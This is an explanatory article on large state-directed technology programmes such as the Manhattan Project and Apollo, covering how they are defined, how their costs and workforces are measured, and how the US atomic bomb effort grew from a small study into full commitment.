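# Large state-directed technology programmes: how they grow, what they cost and why they are hard to stop

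## What counts as a large state-directed technology programme

A state-directed technology programme is a research and engineering effort for which a government sets the goal, funding and priority, whoever does the work. The best-known examples are the United States' Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, and its Apollo programme, which first landed astronauts on the Moon in 1969. Governments have organised work on missiles, biological weapons and particle accelerators in the same way. Some of these programmes met their goal within a few years, others never came near it, and a few continued long after the reason for starting them had gone.

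### What the government decides

A large state-directed technology programme is what economists call a mission, in which the government picks the target and recruits scientists and engineers to reach it. *The Public Research System and the Issue of Directionality* (Foray, 2024) contrasts missions with research in which scientists choose what to study, as a university physicist with a government grant still does. Most public spending on science falls outside the definition. Foray's classic examples of missions are American weapons research in the Second World War and Apollo. Decisions come from the top, and one public agency coordinates the work, buys the results from a few large suppliers and often runs the operation as well. Most of the effort goes into applied research, development and deployment.

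In such a programme, the government is also the customer. Mowery, Nelson and Martin point out in *Technology policy and global warming* that federal agencies designed, funded and managed both the Manhattan Project and Apollo, and that the government was in effect the only buyer. Neither programme had to persuade households or power companies to adopt its technology. Foray, Mowery and Nelson (2012) add in *Public R&D and social challenges* that both programmes ended when they reached their technical objectives. But the work did not always end with the programme, since the United States went on making atomic weapons after the Manhattan Project closed.

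American energy research after the 1973 oil embargo is a borderline case. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* identifies at least three goals that sometimes conflicted: a wider range of energy sources, commercially viable products, and environmental protection. The government funded the research and set its general direction, but the eventual buyers were private firms and consumers, and there was no single thing to build and no clear point at which the work would be complete.

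A programme needs priority as well as money, though priority is easier to overlook. Especially in wartime, steel, electricity and skilled people may already be committed elsewhere, so the programme needs a claim on them that overrides others. Japanese physicists worked on atomic weapons during the Second World War and built several cyclotrons, machines that accelerate particles for nuclear experiments. But according to *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling 2010), an official history from the US Department of Energy, the Japanese effort could not keep a high priority as shortages grew worse.

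A programme can be state-directed even if the government does not do the work with its own staff. Wellerstein (2013), in *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project*, describes the bomb as a joint product of the armed forces, civilian government, industrial contractors and academic scientists, all of them necessary. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the weapon and dominates the popular picture of the project, took only about 4% of the money, and most of the rest went on factories. Nobody at the top needs to understand the whole programme either. The essay *Designing and managing large technologies*, which draws on the historian Thomas Hughes's studies of American defence and engineering projects, argues that no single leader of an effort this size has the entire plan in mind. The plan is instead spread across committees, reporting routines and reviews.

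### Seven programmes

Seven cases cover most of the range, from complete success to abandonment half-way.

| Programme | Years | Sponsor | Goal | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 1942–1946 | US Army | Atomic bomb | Successful test and use in war, 1945 |
| Soviet bomb programme | 1942–1949 | Soviet government | Atomic bomb | First successful test, 1949 |
| German uranium work | 1939–1945 | German army, later the Reich Research Council | Uses of nuclear fission, including weapons | No bomb |
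| US missile build-up | Late 1950s into the 1960s | US Department of Defense | Long-range nuclear missiles | A large missile force |
| Apollo | 1960–1973 | NASA, the US space agency | Landing on the Moon and safe return | Six landings, 1969–1972 |
| Soviet biological weapons programme | Late 1920s–1992 | Soviet government | Weapons made from disease agents | A large hidden network of laboratories and factories |
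| Superconducting Super Collider | 1987–1993 | US Department of Energy | The world's most powerful particle accelerator | Cancellation during construction |

The Manhattan Project grew out of a letter that the economist Alexander Sachs brought to President Franklin Roosevelt in October 1939. In it, Albert Einstein warned that uranium bombs might be possible and that Germany might be working on them. Roosevelt set up a small committee. The Army Corps of Engineers took over the work in 1942 and delivered a working bomb three years later.

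The Soviet atomic bomb programme began after the physicist Georgy Flyorov, who suspected that the Western Allies were working on a bomb, urged Stalin in 1942 to start research. Igor Kurchatov led the early work in Moscow. In August 1949 Soviet scientists exploded a device that roughly followed the design of the American plutonium bomb.

Germany had a head start. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered nuclear fission in Berlin at the end of 1938, and the army was sponsoring research within months. But the army gave up control in 1942, and by Gosling's account the Germans were little nearer to a weapon at the end of the war than at its beginning. The Allies did not learn until 1944 that Germany had made so little progress.

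The United States was already developing long-range missiles when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. The next month a government panel, the Gaither Committee, gave President Eisenhower an alarming estimate of Soviet missile strength, and politicians began to speak of a "missile gap". The Soviet Union did not have a lead in missiles, but the United States went ahead with its build-up. The Minuteman missile entered service in 1962, and a later model is still in use.

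Apollo was also a response to the Soviet Union putting the first human in space in April 1961. The following month, President Kennedy asked Congress to pay for a Moon landing before the end of the decade. Apollo 11 landed five months before that deadline.

The Soviet Union began working on biological weapons in the late 1920s, but expanded the programme most after 1974, when the government created Biopreparat, an agency that posed as a civilian drug maker. Biopreparat's scientists engineered microbes to resist antibiotics. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after one of its senior biologists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989.

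The Superconducting Super Collider was planned as an underground ring in Texas, 87 kilometres around, where physicists would collide protons. It had no military purpose. Congress cancelled it in 1993, two years after construction started.

### Large, secret and urgent

The Manhattan Project is usually the first example people think of, so they tend to assume that its size, secrecy and urgency go together. In its peak year it cost about 0.4% of American national output. Roosevelt paid for the early research out of discretionary funds so that no congressional committee would have to debate it. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the public learned of the project only when President Truman announced the bombing of Hiroshima. The work was urgent because its founders believed they were in a race with Hitler.

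These properties vary independently. Apollo took about the same share of national output in its peak year, according to the Congressional Research Service, and it also had a deadline, which the president had set in a speech. But its purpose and the opposition to it were public from the start. Wellerstein notes that many Americans at the time saw it as an extravagant piece of Cold War propaganda.

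The Human Genome Project, which ran from 1990 to 2003 and sequenced human DNA, was also under less time pressure. Congress set a target date of 2005 when it established the funding, according to the *Human Genome Project FAQ* from the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI). The researchers finished about two years early, but no enemy would have gained an advantage if they had finished in 2006. They worked unusually openly. NHGRI's fact sheet *Human Genome Project* lists 20 universities and research centres in six countries among the contributors. At a meeting in Bermuda in 1996, they agreed to release stretches of sequence of 2,000 or more DNA letters to the public automatically and quickly, according to NHGRI. The project was large by the standards of biology, but its projected cost of $3 billion was spread over fifteen years and several countries, so unlike the other two it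 never took a noticeable share of a national economy.

Programmes can combine size, secrecy and urgency in other ways. The Soviet biological weapons programme was large and secret, but it ran for decades without a deadline. The Super Collider was large and public, and its supporters had no emergency to point to. German uranium research was secret and stayed small. The American missile build-up was urgent but only half secret, because the supposed missile gap was a theme of the 1960 election campaign while the intelligence that contradicted it remained secret.

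Distinguishing these properties matters when explaining what went wrong with a programme. The Manhattan Project cost far more than its planners first expected, and Wellerstein observes that secrecy hid the overruns from people who might have objected. But the builders were also in a great hurry and making something new. It is impossible to tell from this case alone how much secrecy, haste and novelty each contributed. The Super Collider's cost estimates also rose, in peacetime and in full view of Congress, which suggests at least that secrecy and haste are not the whole explanation.

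A *crash programme* is a state-directed programme that accepts much higher cost in order to finish sooner. The word "crash" comes from the submarine's crash dive, in which the crew skips or compresses the normal steps. American military engineers were using it by late 1940 for radar sets that they built outside the usual purchasing channels. The Manhattan Project and Apollo were both crash programmes, but the Super Collider was not, despite its size.

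### The life of a programme

These programmes tend to go through similar stages: study, full commitment, construction, operation, and then decline, renewal or cancellation. The stages are easy to see in the Manhattan Project because it went through them so fast.

The study stage of the American atomic bomb programme lasted from 1939 until 1942, and for most of that time a small committee got little done. Studies are cheap and governments start many of them, but only a few grow into large programmes. Encouraging calculations from Britain seem to have been a large part of the reason the American study did.

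*Full commitment* is the point at which a government gives a programme a large budget, a single head and priority over other claims on scarce resources. Roosevelt gave tentative approval for an atomic bomb in January 1942 and final approval that December, and General Leslie Groves of the Army Corps of Engineers ran the project. The questions to ask at this stage are what the decision-makers believed about the technology and any rival, and how good their evidence was. Roosevelt's advisers feared a German bomb programme, but Germany was not making a serious effort to produce atomic weapons.

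Construction then took most of the money. The army built factories at Oak Ridge in Tennessee to enrich uranium and others at Hanford in Washington State to make plutonium, because no one knew which route would work. Building quickly raised the cost, and the early estimates turned out to be far off.

Operation began with the test of July 1945 and the bombing of two Japanese cities in August. Germany, the reason for the project, had surrendered by then. Once a programme has produced what it was meant to produce, somebody has to ask whether its original purpose still applies. Wellerstein's account suggests that very few people were in a position to ask this in 1945.

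The Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian body created in 1946, took over the nuclear weapons complex. The complex declined for a few years, then revived as the Cold War set in. Perhaps the hardest question about such programmes is why some revive, some fade and others end by a vote.

The sequence is only a guide. Stages overlap, and crash programmes overlap them on purpose by starting construction before the design is finished. Many programmes also end before completing every stage. German uranium research never got beyond the study stage, and the Super Collider was cancelled during construction.

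*Technological momentum* is Hughes's term for a technical system's growing resistance to change as money, skills, organisations and interests build up around it. A programme can change course quickly while it is still a committee and a few laboratories, but once factories, suppliers and thousands of careers depend on it, the people involved will find reasons to continue.

The idea has to account for the fact that budgets do fall. The Congressional Research Service compared the Manhattan Project, Apollo and energy research, and in all three a rapid rise in funding gave way to a rapid decline. The organisations outlasted the surge in funding: NASA continued after Apollo ended, and the wartime bomb factories passed from one agency to another for decades.

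### The trouble with famous cases

Wellerstein, using an automatic news alert, found a call for "a new Manhattan Project" almost every week, for causes including cancer, solar power, cybersecurity and nutritional supplements. Hardly anyone calls for a new Synthetic Fuels Corporation, the body through which the US government backed large plants for making oil substitutes that were too risky for industry to take on alone. It closed in 1986, after energy prices fell and the Reagan administration withdrew its support.

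The famous programmes are a biased sample because people remember the ones that worked. Suppose that most programmes had strong central leadership, but that it made no difference to whether they succeeded. Most of the successes would still have had it, and a reader who studied only those would conclude that it caused their success. To see the mistake, the reader would have to study the failures, which few people write about.

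Gosling describes wartime atomic work in six countries: the United States, Britain, France, Germany, the Soviet Union and Japan. Only the United States produced a bomb before the war ended. French research fell under German occupation in 1940, and the British, who had done important early theory, lacked the resources to go on alone and joined the Americans. The United States entered the war late and was protected by an ocean on either side. It is hard to say how much of its success came from good management and how much from being the only rich country of the six that was not being bombed. People who study the governance of artificial intelligence now also use the bomb as a precedent, and GovAI's *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* sensibly recommends treating its history as informative about a similar case rather than as an exact guide.

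Adding failures only partly helps. Foray calls any mission a "highly selected episode with no obvious counterfactual", because governments choose these goals for particular reasons at particular moments, and nobody can observe what would have happened in the 1960s without Apollo. Success is also usually judged by whether a programme hit the government's target, which it can do without having been worth the money. Foray cites work by Kantor and Whalley, who found that NASA's Apollo spending lifted local economies about as much as ordinary government spending does. They detected no spread of technology or productivity from the contractors to neighbouring firms.

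## Measuring size in money and people

At their peaks, the Manhattan Project and Apollo took about the same share of national output, but the Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion and Apollo about $26 billion. Published figures for a single programme also differ, sometimes by a factor of three, mostly because they end at different dates, include different activities, or use different methods to convert old dollars into modern ones. Bad data explain a little of the difference.

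### Dollars at the time

Nominal money is the dollars the government spent, at the prices of the day. The historian Stan Norris copied the Manhattan Project's monthly accounts into a comment on Wellerstein's *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (2013). They add up to $1.75 billion to August 1945, when the war ended, and $2.19 billion to the end of 1946.

GovAI gives $1.83 billion for the same period. The difference is $76 million for Project Silverplate, in which the Army Air Forces modified B-29 bombers to carry atomic bombs and trained the crews. It makes sense to count Silverplate, but GovAI seems to have added its cost in 1996 dollars to a total in 1940s dollars. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*, a summary of a long study of American nuclear spending, gives the $76 million in 1996 dollars. At wartime prices Silverplate cost less than $7 million, so the corrected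 total is about $1.76 billion. The 4% error is small compared with the other uncertainties in this section.

In GovAI's breakdown, 60% of the money went to Oak Ridge, 20% to Hanford, 4% to Los Alamos and 4% to research and development elsewhere. The rest went on raw materials such as uranium and graphite, heavy water plants, government overhead and the bombers. The 4% given for Silverplate, the bomber programme, is again too high. *The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) leaves Silverplate out and gives 63% for Oak Ridge and 21% for Hanford. Oak Ridge was so expensive because the army built several kinds of uranium enrichment plant there. The two largest, K-25 and Y-12, each cost more than the whole of Hanford.

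GovAI puts construction at about two thirds of Manhattan Project spending. Wellerstein's figures suggest nearly three quarters, since $1.38 billion of the $1.89 billion spent by the end of 1945 went on "plant". The accounts do not define "plant", which may include large one-off purchases as well as building work. Plant made up 89% of spending at K-25 but only half at Los Alamos.

The heavy spending on factories makes it hard to say what one bomb cost. Brookings divides the wartime total by the four bombs the project had produced, including the test device and one the army never used, and gets $5 billion each in 1996 dollars. But the factories were still there in September 1945, so the fifth bomb must have cost far less. Wellerstein doubts that anyone at the time kept the records needed to work out how much less.

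For Apollo, the harder problem is deciding what to include. NASA told Congress in 1973 that the programme had cost $25.4 billion. The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* gives $25.8 billion for 1960 to 1973, based mostly on NASA's annual budget submissions. Of this, $20.6 billion went on spacecraft, rockets, development and flight operations. The other $5.2 billion paid for buildings, salaries, overhead and the tracking network. People who say Apollo cost about $20 billion have usually left out this second part, although the Moon landings depended on facilities it paid for.

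There is also a case for a higher total of $28 billion, which includes projects that had separate budgets but that NASA needed for the landing. NASA used the two-man Gemini flights to practise meeting another craft in orbit, and it sent robotic probes to map the Moon before astronauts went.

The Congressional Research Service used a much lower figure, $19.4 billion, from a table on NASA's history website. The Space Review's *A new accounting for Apollo* advises against using that table. Among other faults, the table lists no funding for the Saturn I rocket before fiscal year 1964, although the rocket first flew in 1961.

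### Old dollars and new ones

A dollar bought much more in 1944 than it does now, so historians adjust old costs using a price index, a measure of how prices have changed. The choice of index makes a large difference. The best known, the consumer price index, tracks the prices of what households buy, while the GDP deflator covers everything the economy produces. In *Origins of the Nuclear Black Budget* (2011), Wellerstein prefers the deflator for the Manhattan Project because it was a large construction effort, and "atomic bombs are not really consumer goods".

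Published conversions of the Manhattan Project's cost into later dollars are hard to reconcile without knowing how each was done. The Congressional Research Service used the GDP price index to convert $2.2 billion into $22 billion in 2008 dollars. Brookings converted a smaller sum, $1.89 billion, into almost the same amount, $21.6 billion, but in 1996 dollars. Prices rose between 1996 and 2008, so Brookings must have used an index that makes the project look considerably more expensive. In his essay on the project's price, Wellerstein chose an index of production workers' pay because so much of the money went on construction, and got $30 billion in 2012 dollars.

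The inflation-adjusted figures for Apollo are even further apart. BGR's *How Much Did NASA's Apollo Program Actually Cost The US?* uses the consumer price index to convert the $25.8 billion to about $189 billion in 2025 dollars. The Planetary Society gets $309 billion, also in 2025 dollars, using an index that NASA designed for aerospace projects. That index gives a lot of weight to engineers' wages and the price of specialised materials, which have risen faster than the price of groceries.

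One can also compare spending as a share of the economy, without adjusting for prices. Casey Dreier, who compiled The Planetary Society's figures, calculates that the United States would have had to spend $655 billion to make the same relative effort in 2020.

Apollo therefore cost $189 billion, $309 billion or $655 billion, depending on the measure. The $189 billion figure, from the consumer index, is the right one for comparing Apollo with what else taxpayers could have bought. The $309 billion figure, from the aerospace index, is roughly what NASA would pay to do the same work again in the same way. The $655 billion figure measures how much the country was willing to give up, which is usually what people mean when they ask for "another Apollo", but it is not an estimate of what another Moon landing would cost.

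### Shares of the economy and the budget

A programme's share of GDP is its spending in one year divided by the country's output in that year. This calculation needs no price index, because both numbers are in the same year's dollars.

The Manhattan Project spent $939 million in 1944, its most expensive year, or about 0.4% of GDP. GovAI gives the 0.4% figure in its detailed account of the project's resources, but an earlier passage puts the peak at about "a two-thousandth of GDP", or 0.05%. The lower figure cannot be right, because it would require a 1944 GDP of $1.9 trillion, about eight times the actual figure. The Congressional Research Service also gives 0.4%, though a note to its table dates the peak to 1946. Spending in 1946 was only $281 million, so the 0.4% must belong to 1944.

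Some writers put Apollo's peak spending at 0.4% of GDP and others at 0.8%. The lower figure, which the Congressional Research Service gives, covers Apollo alone. The higher one covers all of NASA, which was also paying for Gemini, scientific satellites, planetary probes and aircraft research.

The Congressional Research Service's own numbers do not quite show this. It reports that Apollo received $3.0 billion of NASA's $4.5 billion in 1966, which would put the whole agency at 0.6%. But the $4.5 billion leaves out NASA's separate accounts for construction and administration, an omission The Space Review found in the same historical tables. Including those accounts brings the agency close to 0.8%. The figure for Apollo alone, 0.4%, is the better comparison with the Manhattan Project, whose figure covers only the bomb.

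Adjusted for inflation, Apollo's spending peaked in 1966, three years before the first Moon landing. In nominal dollars, spending was slightly higher in 1967 ($3.38 billion) than in 1966 ($3.33 billion).

Apollo was a larger programme than the Manhattan Project. Both peaked at 0.4% of GDP, but Apollo stayed near its peak for much longer. GovAI calculates that the Manhattan Project's total cost to August 1945 was about 0.75% of one year's GDP. Dreier's $655 billion for Apollo was about 3% of American GDP in 2020, so by this measure Apollo was around four times as large. The Manhattan Project's spending was more concentrated, with about half the wartime total in a single year.

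At their peaks, the Manhattan Project took 1.0% of federal spending and Apollo took 2.2%, according to the Congressional Research Service. Since both took 0.4% of GDP, the difference must come from the size of the federal budget, which was about 40% of the economy at the height of the war and less than 20% in 1966. GovAI calculates that the Manhattan Project cost as much as nine days of American war spending, and the country spent about three times as much on tanks.

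A cumulative total can also be misleading if the money was spent over a long period. The United States spent $118 billion on energy research between 1974 and 2008, in 2008 dollars. On the Congressional Research Service's figures, this was more than Apollo's $98 billion and over five times the cost of the Manhattan Project. But the spending was spread over 35 years, and even in its peak year energy research received only 0.1% of GDP and 0.5% of federal spending. Depending on which figure they quoted, someone could argue that the country had already tried an "energy Apollo" or that it never had.

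None of these measures reveals much about resources that money could not easily buy. GovAI estimates that scientific work made up only 8% of the Manhattan Project's cost, but good physicists were very scarce, and other wartime projects such as radar needed them too. Nobody carefully counted the project's scientists, but the Atomic Heritage Foundation suggests that there were between 6,000 and 10,000.

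Electricity was another scarce resource. Wellerstein cites records, found by the researcher Cameron Reed, showing that Oak Ridge used about 0.9% of all the electricity in the United States. He was replying to a reader who quoted the popular claim that it used a seventh, which is far too high.

### Counting people

Employment figures need no conversion, but there is more than one way to count workers. *Peak employment* is the largest number of people working on a programme at one time. *Cumulative employment* is the number of people hired over the programme's whole life. A *person-year* is one person's work for a year, or two people's work for six months each.

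The best figures for the Manhattan Project come from the *Manhattan District History*, a classified history that General Groves commissioned in late 1944. Its volume on personnel lists monthly totals from April 1944 onwards. The peak came in June 1944, when contractors for the Manhattan District, the army organisation that ran the project, employed 125,310 people, of whom 84,547 were building the plants and 40,763 were operating them or doing research.

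By August 1945 the total had fallen to 88,393 people, about 70% of them in operations and research. The figures exclude soldiers, and the army eventually had authority to assign about 6,000 enlisted men to the project.

At its peak, the project employed slightly less than one American in a thousand. But many of the people on the payroll in June 1944 had joined since January. Turnover among construction workers at Hanford averaged 20% a month between April and June 1944, and at Oak Ridge it averaged 17% a month between February and April. It was much lower among the people who ran the plants. The Tennessee Eastman Corporation, which operated Y-12, lost 6.6% of its workers a month in early 1945.

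At Hanford, three construction workers resigned for every one whom the contractor, du Pont, dismissed. Illness was the most common reason for resigning, and the Manhattan District blamed a quarter of these illnesses on dust. Only 2% of those who resigned complained about wages, but pay did matter. In August 1943 du Pont cut the working week from 58 hours to 48, against Groves's advice, and more electricians and steamfitters began to leave. After Groves ordered a 54-hour week in September, turnover fell and recruitment improved, apparently because the men wanted the overtime.

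High turnover is what makes cumulative employment so much larger than the peak. Suppose that a site always has 100,000 workers and loses 17% of them each month. It must hire 17,000 replacements a month, or 204,000 in a year. By the end of the year it will have employed 304,000 people, even though there were never more than 100,000 on the payroll. More generally, everyone a programme has hired has either left or is still there, so:

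*total hires = workers still employed at the end + (monthly turnover rate × the sum of all the monthly payrolls)*

Adding up the number of people on the payroll each month gives the total work in person-months, and dividing by twelve gives person-years. The Manhattan District's table yields about 156,000 person-years from April 1944 to August 1945. GovAI estimates 220,000 for the whole project up to August 1945, which leaves about 64,000 for the build-up before April 1944.

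These figures allow a rough check on how many people the project hired. The 220,000 person-years equal 2.64 million person-months, and GovAI attributes about two thirds of them to construction. If construction workers left at 18.5% a month, halfway between the Hanford and Oak Ridge rates, and everyone else left at 6.6%, average turnover was about 14.5% a month, or about 383,000 departures in total. Adding the 88,000 people still employed in August 1945 gives a little over 470,000 hires.

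Wellerstein reached a similar number by a different method. He used a chart in the personnel volume that shows about 610,000 hires by the end of 1946. He found that a replacement rate of about 17% a month would roughly reproduce this total, then subtracted the people hired after August 1945, which left about 485,000. The two estimates probably agree more closely than the data justify, since each measured turnover rate covers only three months and the true rate varied a great deal. The evidence doesn't support a figure more precise than "about half a million".

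Even that may be too high as a count of individuals, because the same person could be hired more than once. The Manhattan District set up offices where interviewers tried to persuade departing workers to go back to their old jobs or take another job on the same site. A carpenter who resigned from one contractor and joined another a week later could appear in the records twice, though nobody knows how often this happened.

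The right measure of a workforce depends on the question being asked. Housing planners at Oak Ridge needed to know peak employment. Cumulative employment matters for questions about secrecy or radiation exposure, since even someone who worked at Hanford for a month could have learned secrets or been exposed. Person-years are best for comparing how much labour two programmes needed, because they account for how long people worked. The Manhattan Project employed half a million people, but the average job lasted only a little over five months.

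Apollo's employment figures are less detailed. The usual estimate is about 400,000 people at the peak in the mid-1960s. About 36,000 of them were NASA staff, and most of the rest worked for contractors. Like the 0.8% of GDP, this count covers everyone working on NASA programmes, not only Apollo. There seems to be no equivalent of the Manhattan District's hiring chart, so Apollo's cumulative employment is unknown. It must have been higher than the peak, so the 400,000 is not directly comparable with the Manhattan Project's half a million, which is a cumulative total.

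### The Soviet bomb programme

The evidence for the Soviet programme is much weaker. Wellerstein mentions estimates that it employed about 600,000 people in all, but gives no source for them. With a Soviet population of around 170 million, this would be about one person in 280, almost the same proportion as had worked on the American bomb by August 1945.

The match may well be a coincidence. It is unclear what period the 600,000 covers, whether it includes uranium miners, and how many of the people counted were prisoners. The Soviet government used forced labour in mining and on construction sites, and an estimate that included all the prisoners could be very different from one that counted only paid employees.

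Prison labour also makes the comparison with the United States harder to interpret. American workers could resign, and huge numbers did. Replacing them raised cumulative employment without adding any work. Wellerstein suspects that fewer Soviet workers were free to leave if they disliked the conditions. If 600,000 Soviet workers stayed for an average of two years, they would have done more than five times as much work as the Americans did by August 1945. Two years is only an illustration, but it shows that similar employment totals can represent very different amounts of work.

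There is no reliable figure for the programme's cost in money, and a total in roubles would be hard to use because the Soviet state set wages and prices itself and could make prisoners work for little or nothing. An estimate of the programme's burden would also have to include what those people would otherwise have been doing, which no budget recorded.

### The three programmes compared

The table gives inflation-adjusted costs in 2008 dollars because the Congressional Research Service converted the costs of both American programmes to that year. The higher figure for Apollo is the Service's figure scaled up to match the more complete nominal cost of $25.8 billion.

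| Measure | Manhattan Project | Apollo | Soviet bomb programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal cost | About $1.8 billion to August 1945; $2.19 billion to the end of 1946 | $25.8 billion, 1960–1973 | No reliable figure |
| Cost in 2008 dollars | $22 billion to the end of 1946 | $98 billion, or about $130 billion on the fuller count | No reliable figure |
| Share of GDP in the peak year | 0.4% (1944) | 0.4% (1966); close to 0.8% for all of NASA | Unknown |
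| Whole cost as a share of one year's GDP | About 0.75%, to August 1945 | About 3% | Unknown |
| Share of federal spending at the peak | 1.0% | 2.2% | Not applicable |
| Peak employment | 125,310 contractor employees (June 1944) | About 400,000, including other NASA work | Unknown |
| Cumulative employment | About 485,000 to August 1945; about 610,000 hires to the end of 1946 | Unknown | Perhaps 600,000, from an unnamed source; number of prisoners unknown |
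| Person-years | About 220,000 to August 1945 | Unknown | Unknown |

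## How a small study becomes a full commitment

By GovAI's count, the United States spent about $15 million on the atomic bomb in the three years before September 1942, and more than a hundred times as much in the next three. Most of the $15 million came late in the first period. The physicist Henry Smyth traces the growth in spending in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official account that the army released in August 1945.

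| Date | What the money was for | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| February 1940 | First purchase of materials | $6,000 |
| November 1940 | Contract with Columbia University for reactor experiments | $40,000 |
| November 1941 | All sixteen projects approved by then | About $300,000 |
| December 1941 | Estimate for pilot plants and related research | $4–5 million |
| May 1942 | Estimate for taking five production methods to full scale | $500 million |

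Nobody in 1939 had to decide whether to spend $2 billion.

### Two years of small sums

In March 1939, a few weeks after physicists confirmed nuclear fission, George Pegram of Columbia University telephoned the Navy Department and arranged for his colleague Enrico Fermi to explain it. The navy asked them to keep it informed. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee physicist who feared a German bomb, tried to reach President Roosevelt. He enlisted Albert Einstein and then Alexander Sachs, an economist who could get an appointment with the president. More than two months passed before Roosevelt saw Sachs, and according to the Department of Energy, Szilard and his colleagues took the delay as a sign that Roosevelt did not take the danger seriously.

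Roosevelt quickly set up the Uranium Committee, which first met on 21 October 1939 under Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards. By 1 November it had told the president that a bomb was a possibility and asked for 4 tons of graphite and 50 tons of uranium oxide. Very little happened before the committee met again in April 1940. By then, news had arrived that a large part of the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute in Berlin was working on uranium. Most of those present seem to have wanted to go faster, but they made no definite recommendation because they preferred to wait for Columbia's measurement of how many neutrons carbon absorbs, which was nearly finished.

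The government had money for military research. In June 1940 Roosevelt put the Uranium Committee under the new National Defense Research Committee, chaired by the engineer Vannevar Bush. By November 1941, Smyth notes, Bush's organisation had approved several million dollars for a single radar laboratory. Radar already worked, but the American uranium scientists had not yet settled on a bomb design that would work. For two years, GovAI explains, they did not consider using fast neutrons. With slow neutrons, the heat of the reaction would push the uranium apart before much of it had exploded.

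Katja Grace studied Szilard's efforts in work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *New report* gives her conclusion that the famous letter led to the Uranium Committee, but that the committee does not appear to have caused the later acceleration. The spending figures support her conclusion. The committee paid for useful measurements at Columbia, but on its own it might have gone on paying for measurements for years.

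### A British estimate

In early 1940, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Britain, calculated that a fast-neutron bomb would need only a pound or two of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that fissions most easily. An earlier French estimate, for a less practical arrangement, had been 44 tons. The British government set up a group of scientists, the MAUD Committee, to investigate.

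The MAUD Committee (1941) reported in July 1941 that a bomb with 25 pounds of uranium-235 would explode with the force of 1,800 tons of TNT. It estimated that a plant making three bombs a month would cost about £5 million, or $20 million, and could produce enough uranium-235 for one bomb by late 1943. The members wrote that they had begun their work "with more skepticism than belief".

The British report's price was far too low. GovAI calculates that the American uranium plants cost more than forty times as much, and they produced bombs much more slowly. But the report gave officials a size, a price and a date, which they could accept or reject. Two months earlier, *Report of the Uranium Committee*, from a US National Academy of Sciences panel under the physicist Arthur Compton, had recommended six months of intensified effort, and Bush's committee had responded with $267,000. The people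 who wrote the British report also had high credibility with Bush, his colleague James Conant and Roosevelt himself, according to the Department of Energy's *The MAUD Report*. An accurate price might have led officials to drop the idea in 1941.

Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, flew to the United States in late August 1941, ostensibly to discuss radar, and asked Briggs why the British had heard almost nothing back about the report. He found that Briggs had locked the papers in a safe without showing them to his own Uranium Committee. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Britain's Early Input* (2014) quotes Oliphant as "amazed and distressed". Oliphant told the committee to forget about power plants and concentrate on a bomb, which he said would cost $25 million. He then went to see Ernest Lawrence, an influential physicist at Berkeley, followed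 by Conant, Bush and Fermi.

Bush's own London office had sent him a draft of the report in July, so he did not depend on Briggs for his information. Conant received the official version on 3 October, and Bush spoke to Roosevelt six days later. Oliphant probably contributed by getting leading American physicists, above all Lawrence, to press Bush to act. Smyth mentions Oliphant's visit only as the occasion for one of many informal discussions.

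Lawrence also sat on the Academy panel, which Bush asked for a further review that autumn. Lawrence had talked to Oliphant, so the panel's assessment was less independent of the British one than it looked. Smyth treats the panel's conclusions as independent because its members never received the MAUD report.

### From approval to priority

On 9 October 1941 Bush presented the British findings to Roosevelt and Vice President Henry Wallace. Roosevelt told him to move as fast as possible on research and to find out what a bomb would cost, but to come back before starting production. He also said he could find the money, according to the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*. Strictly speaking, Roosevelt had approved a larger study, but as the physicist Cameron Reed points out, the government's official historians regard this meeting as the fundamental decision to proceed.

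The Academy panel's November report, which the National Security Archive has published, made the next step easy to approve. The panel estimated that a plant to separate uranium-235 would cost $50 million to $100 million, but described the immediate needs as "relatively moderate". Conant announced an "all out" effort on 6 December 1941, the day before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, so American entry into the war cannot explain the decision, although it must have made the decision easier to carry out. Less than two weeks later, Lawrence's laboratory received $400,000, more than the government had approved for all uranium projects up to November.

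By March 1942 the scientists were more confident. Bush (1942) told the president in *Bush-FDR Letter* that a bomb would be more powerful than previously thought and would apparently need less material. In May Conant counted five production methods with about equal chances of success. He also asked whether atomic bombs would decide the war or merely be a useful addition to existing weapons. Nobody knew, but if they would decide the war, there was almost no limit to what the country should spend on them. On 17 June Roosevelt approved a plan that included full-scale plants.

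The project still needed steel after it was approved. Bush and Conant had warned that moving quickly would take scientists and materials from other war work, and they proposed starting with the parts that would interfere least. Colonel James Marshall, the first officer in charge, put off buying a site in Tennessee while he studied the matter further. The Department of Energy's *Groves and the MED* describes a summer when nobody had the authority to settle disagreements between the scientists and the army.

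Groves took over on 17 September 1942. The next day he sent his deputy, Kenneth Nichols, to buy 1,200 tons of uranium ore, and the day after that he asked the head of the War Production Board for AAA priority, according to the Y-12 National Security Complex. In the same two days he acted to obtain the Tennessee site.

Manufacturers had to schedule orders according to wartime priority ratings such as AA-3, AA-1 and, for emergencies, AAA. GovAI dates the project's AA-1 rating to September 1942, but the Manhattan District's history shows that the project started at AA-3 in July 1942 and reached AA-1 only in July 1944. On 26 September 1942, Groves obtained authority to assign AAA to particular orders when a lower rating would not be enough. The general rating was deliberately kept modest because a higher one would have attracted attention.

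By the end of September, the project had a single head, a claim on scarce materials and the president's approval for large plants. Gosling considers that so many smaller decisions had made Roosevelt's final approval that December inevitable.

### What changed between 1939 and 1942

Szilard could point to a threat and had access to the president through Sachs, but he got only $6,000. The programme grew only after officials also had a feasibility estimate they believed, and serious construction began only after they gave the programme to an organisation that could spend hundreds of millions of dollars. The summer of 1942 is good evidence that the organisation mattered, because the work still dragged even though the estimate, the threat and the president's support were all in place.

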